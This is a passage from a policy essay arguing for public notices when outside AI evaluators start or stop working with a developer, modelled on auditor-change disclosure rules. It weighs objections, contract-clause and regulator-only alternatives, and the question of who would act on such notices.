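One reply is to remove the benefit of pulling out. If every developer had to state with each release who had evaluated the model, a developer with no evaluators would have to publish that fact. It would avoid the risk of one embarrassing notice but would certainly have to publish another. The accord's six signatories have also promised to use outside auditors or evaluators.

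That doesn't fully answer the objection, because embedded evaluators have far deeper access than any of these promises require, and a developer could reduce that access to the minimum without breaking them. This is a good reason to begin with a rule that covers only when an engagement starts, when it ends and who ended it. The rule could later cover why it ended, if evaluators keep their deeper access.

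**Notices may reveal security flaws.** Bucknall and colleagues point out that leaked details of a model's safeguards could help people bypass them. If an evaluator announced that it had left because a developer wouldn't fix a flaw in its bioweapons filter, attackers would learn of the flaw. Evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that developers could train on.

The confidential annex deals with most of this, but even "disagreement over findings" on a test of safeguards shows an attacker where to look. The regulator should be able to delay disclosure of the category and the explanation for perhaps 30 days while the developer makes repairs, but not disclosure that the engagement ended.

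The stated reasons will probably become boilerplate, as lawyers for both sides learn which category attracts the least attention and the 100-word explanations start to look alike. But the most useful fact about auditor dismissals was the date, which is hard to turn into boilerplate. So is the list of the access the developer agreed to give and the access it gave.

**Harmless exits may cause alarm.** In the earlier example, 45 of the 75 withdrawals were from sound developers, so most of the companies in the headlines would have done nothing wrong. Some developers are now publicly traded, and a short seller could make a lot of money by making an evaluator's budget cut sound frightening.

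Routine completion notices would help, and so would a category for withdrawals caused by the evaluator's own staffing or funding. American investors also seem to have taken unexplained auditor resignations calmly, since Beneish and colleagues found no significant reaction to them. But auditors' exits had been public for decades by then, and the first few AI notices would probably cause more concern than they deserved.

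Evaluators may stay on to avoid filing, which could leave readers worse off than having no rule. An evaluator that has lost confidence in a developer might finish the job badly to avoid a public dispute, and its name would then appear in the system card. If 20 evaluators would otherwise have left silently and eight of them now stay, the public hears of 12 exits instead of none, but it also sees eight endorsements it shouldn't trust.

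Section 10A avoids much of this problem because an auditor's duty to report is the same whether it stays or resigns. An AI rule can copy that by requiring a notice when access is reduced, whether or not the evaluator stays. The evaluator then gains little by staying.

Overall, these objections are stronger against publishing why an engagement ended than against publishing facts about it, so someone who accepts them all could still support a public register of when engagements start and end.

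### Alternatives to a disclosure rule

A contract clause is the quickest option. Joe Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation for now, so it may also be the only realistic option there. The clause could be two sentences long:

> Either party may state publicly that this engagement began, whether and when it ended, and which party ended it. Nothing else in this agreement limits that right.

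An evaluator that insisted on this clause could lose the work to one that didn't, so it would be better for evaluators to adopt it together. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard that METR staff helped write, would be a natural place for it. METR's pilot offered companies a silent exit, but METR has written that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the public learns.

The timing is good too, because the accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December. According to Stan, each is also due to announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by then. A company could put the clause in the auditor's contract and the promise in the roadmap.

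A notice that goes only to a regulator avoids false alarms and most of the security problem, but its value depends entirely on what the regulator does, which outsiders can't see. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the American government agreed on a voluntary framework with leading developers in August but did not publish its rules. If officials received confidential exit notices under similar arrangements, the public couldn't tell whether anyone had read the notices.

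Mandatory evaluation would make exits matter more, because a developer that lost its evaluator would have to find another. A notice would still be needed, because a developer could comply by finding a lenient successor within a week. Assigning evaluators to developers would largely solve that problem and make dismissals rare. Evaluators could still withdraw and developers could still withhold access, so the public would need to hear about both. If only one reform were possible, assignment would probably improve evaluations more than a notice would, but it would take far longer to set up than a register.

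### Who would act on a notice

Few outside findings have led to any documented response from developers, and exit notices could also get no response unless someone has a reason to use them.

Investors would react fastest, but only to exits that might cost them money, and many developers have no public shareholders. Customers have more varied interests. A hospital that uses Larch 4 to draft medical notes might want to pause new uses until Arden finds a successor to Tarn. But few customers will check a register, so writing the consequence into the purchase contract would be more reliable. Brundage and colleagues want governments to build auditing requirements into their own purchasing, especially for health and defence. A government buyer could add a clause requiring a review within 30 days of an unexplained exit.

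Insurers could do something similar by making prompt notice a condition of cover. Unlike an ordinary customer, an insurer can also ask for the confidential details before it renews a policy. Both measures depend on insurers offering cover for AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude those risks from their policies.

A regulator is the best candidate because it can demand answers from both sides. The SEC received about 2,800 auditor-change notices in fiscal 2002. According to GAO, its staff reviewed all of them and asked companies for more information where needed. They also checked the notices for cases where an auditor should have filed a Section 10A report but hadn't. There would be far fewer exits from AI evaluations, so one or two officials could call both parties after each one. In the Tarn case, they could ask to see the incident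 log.
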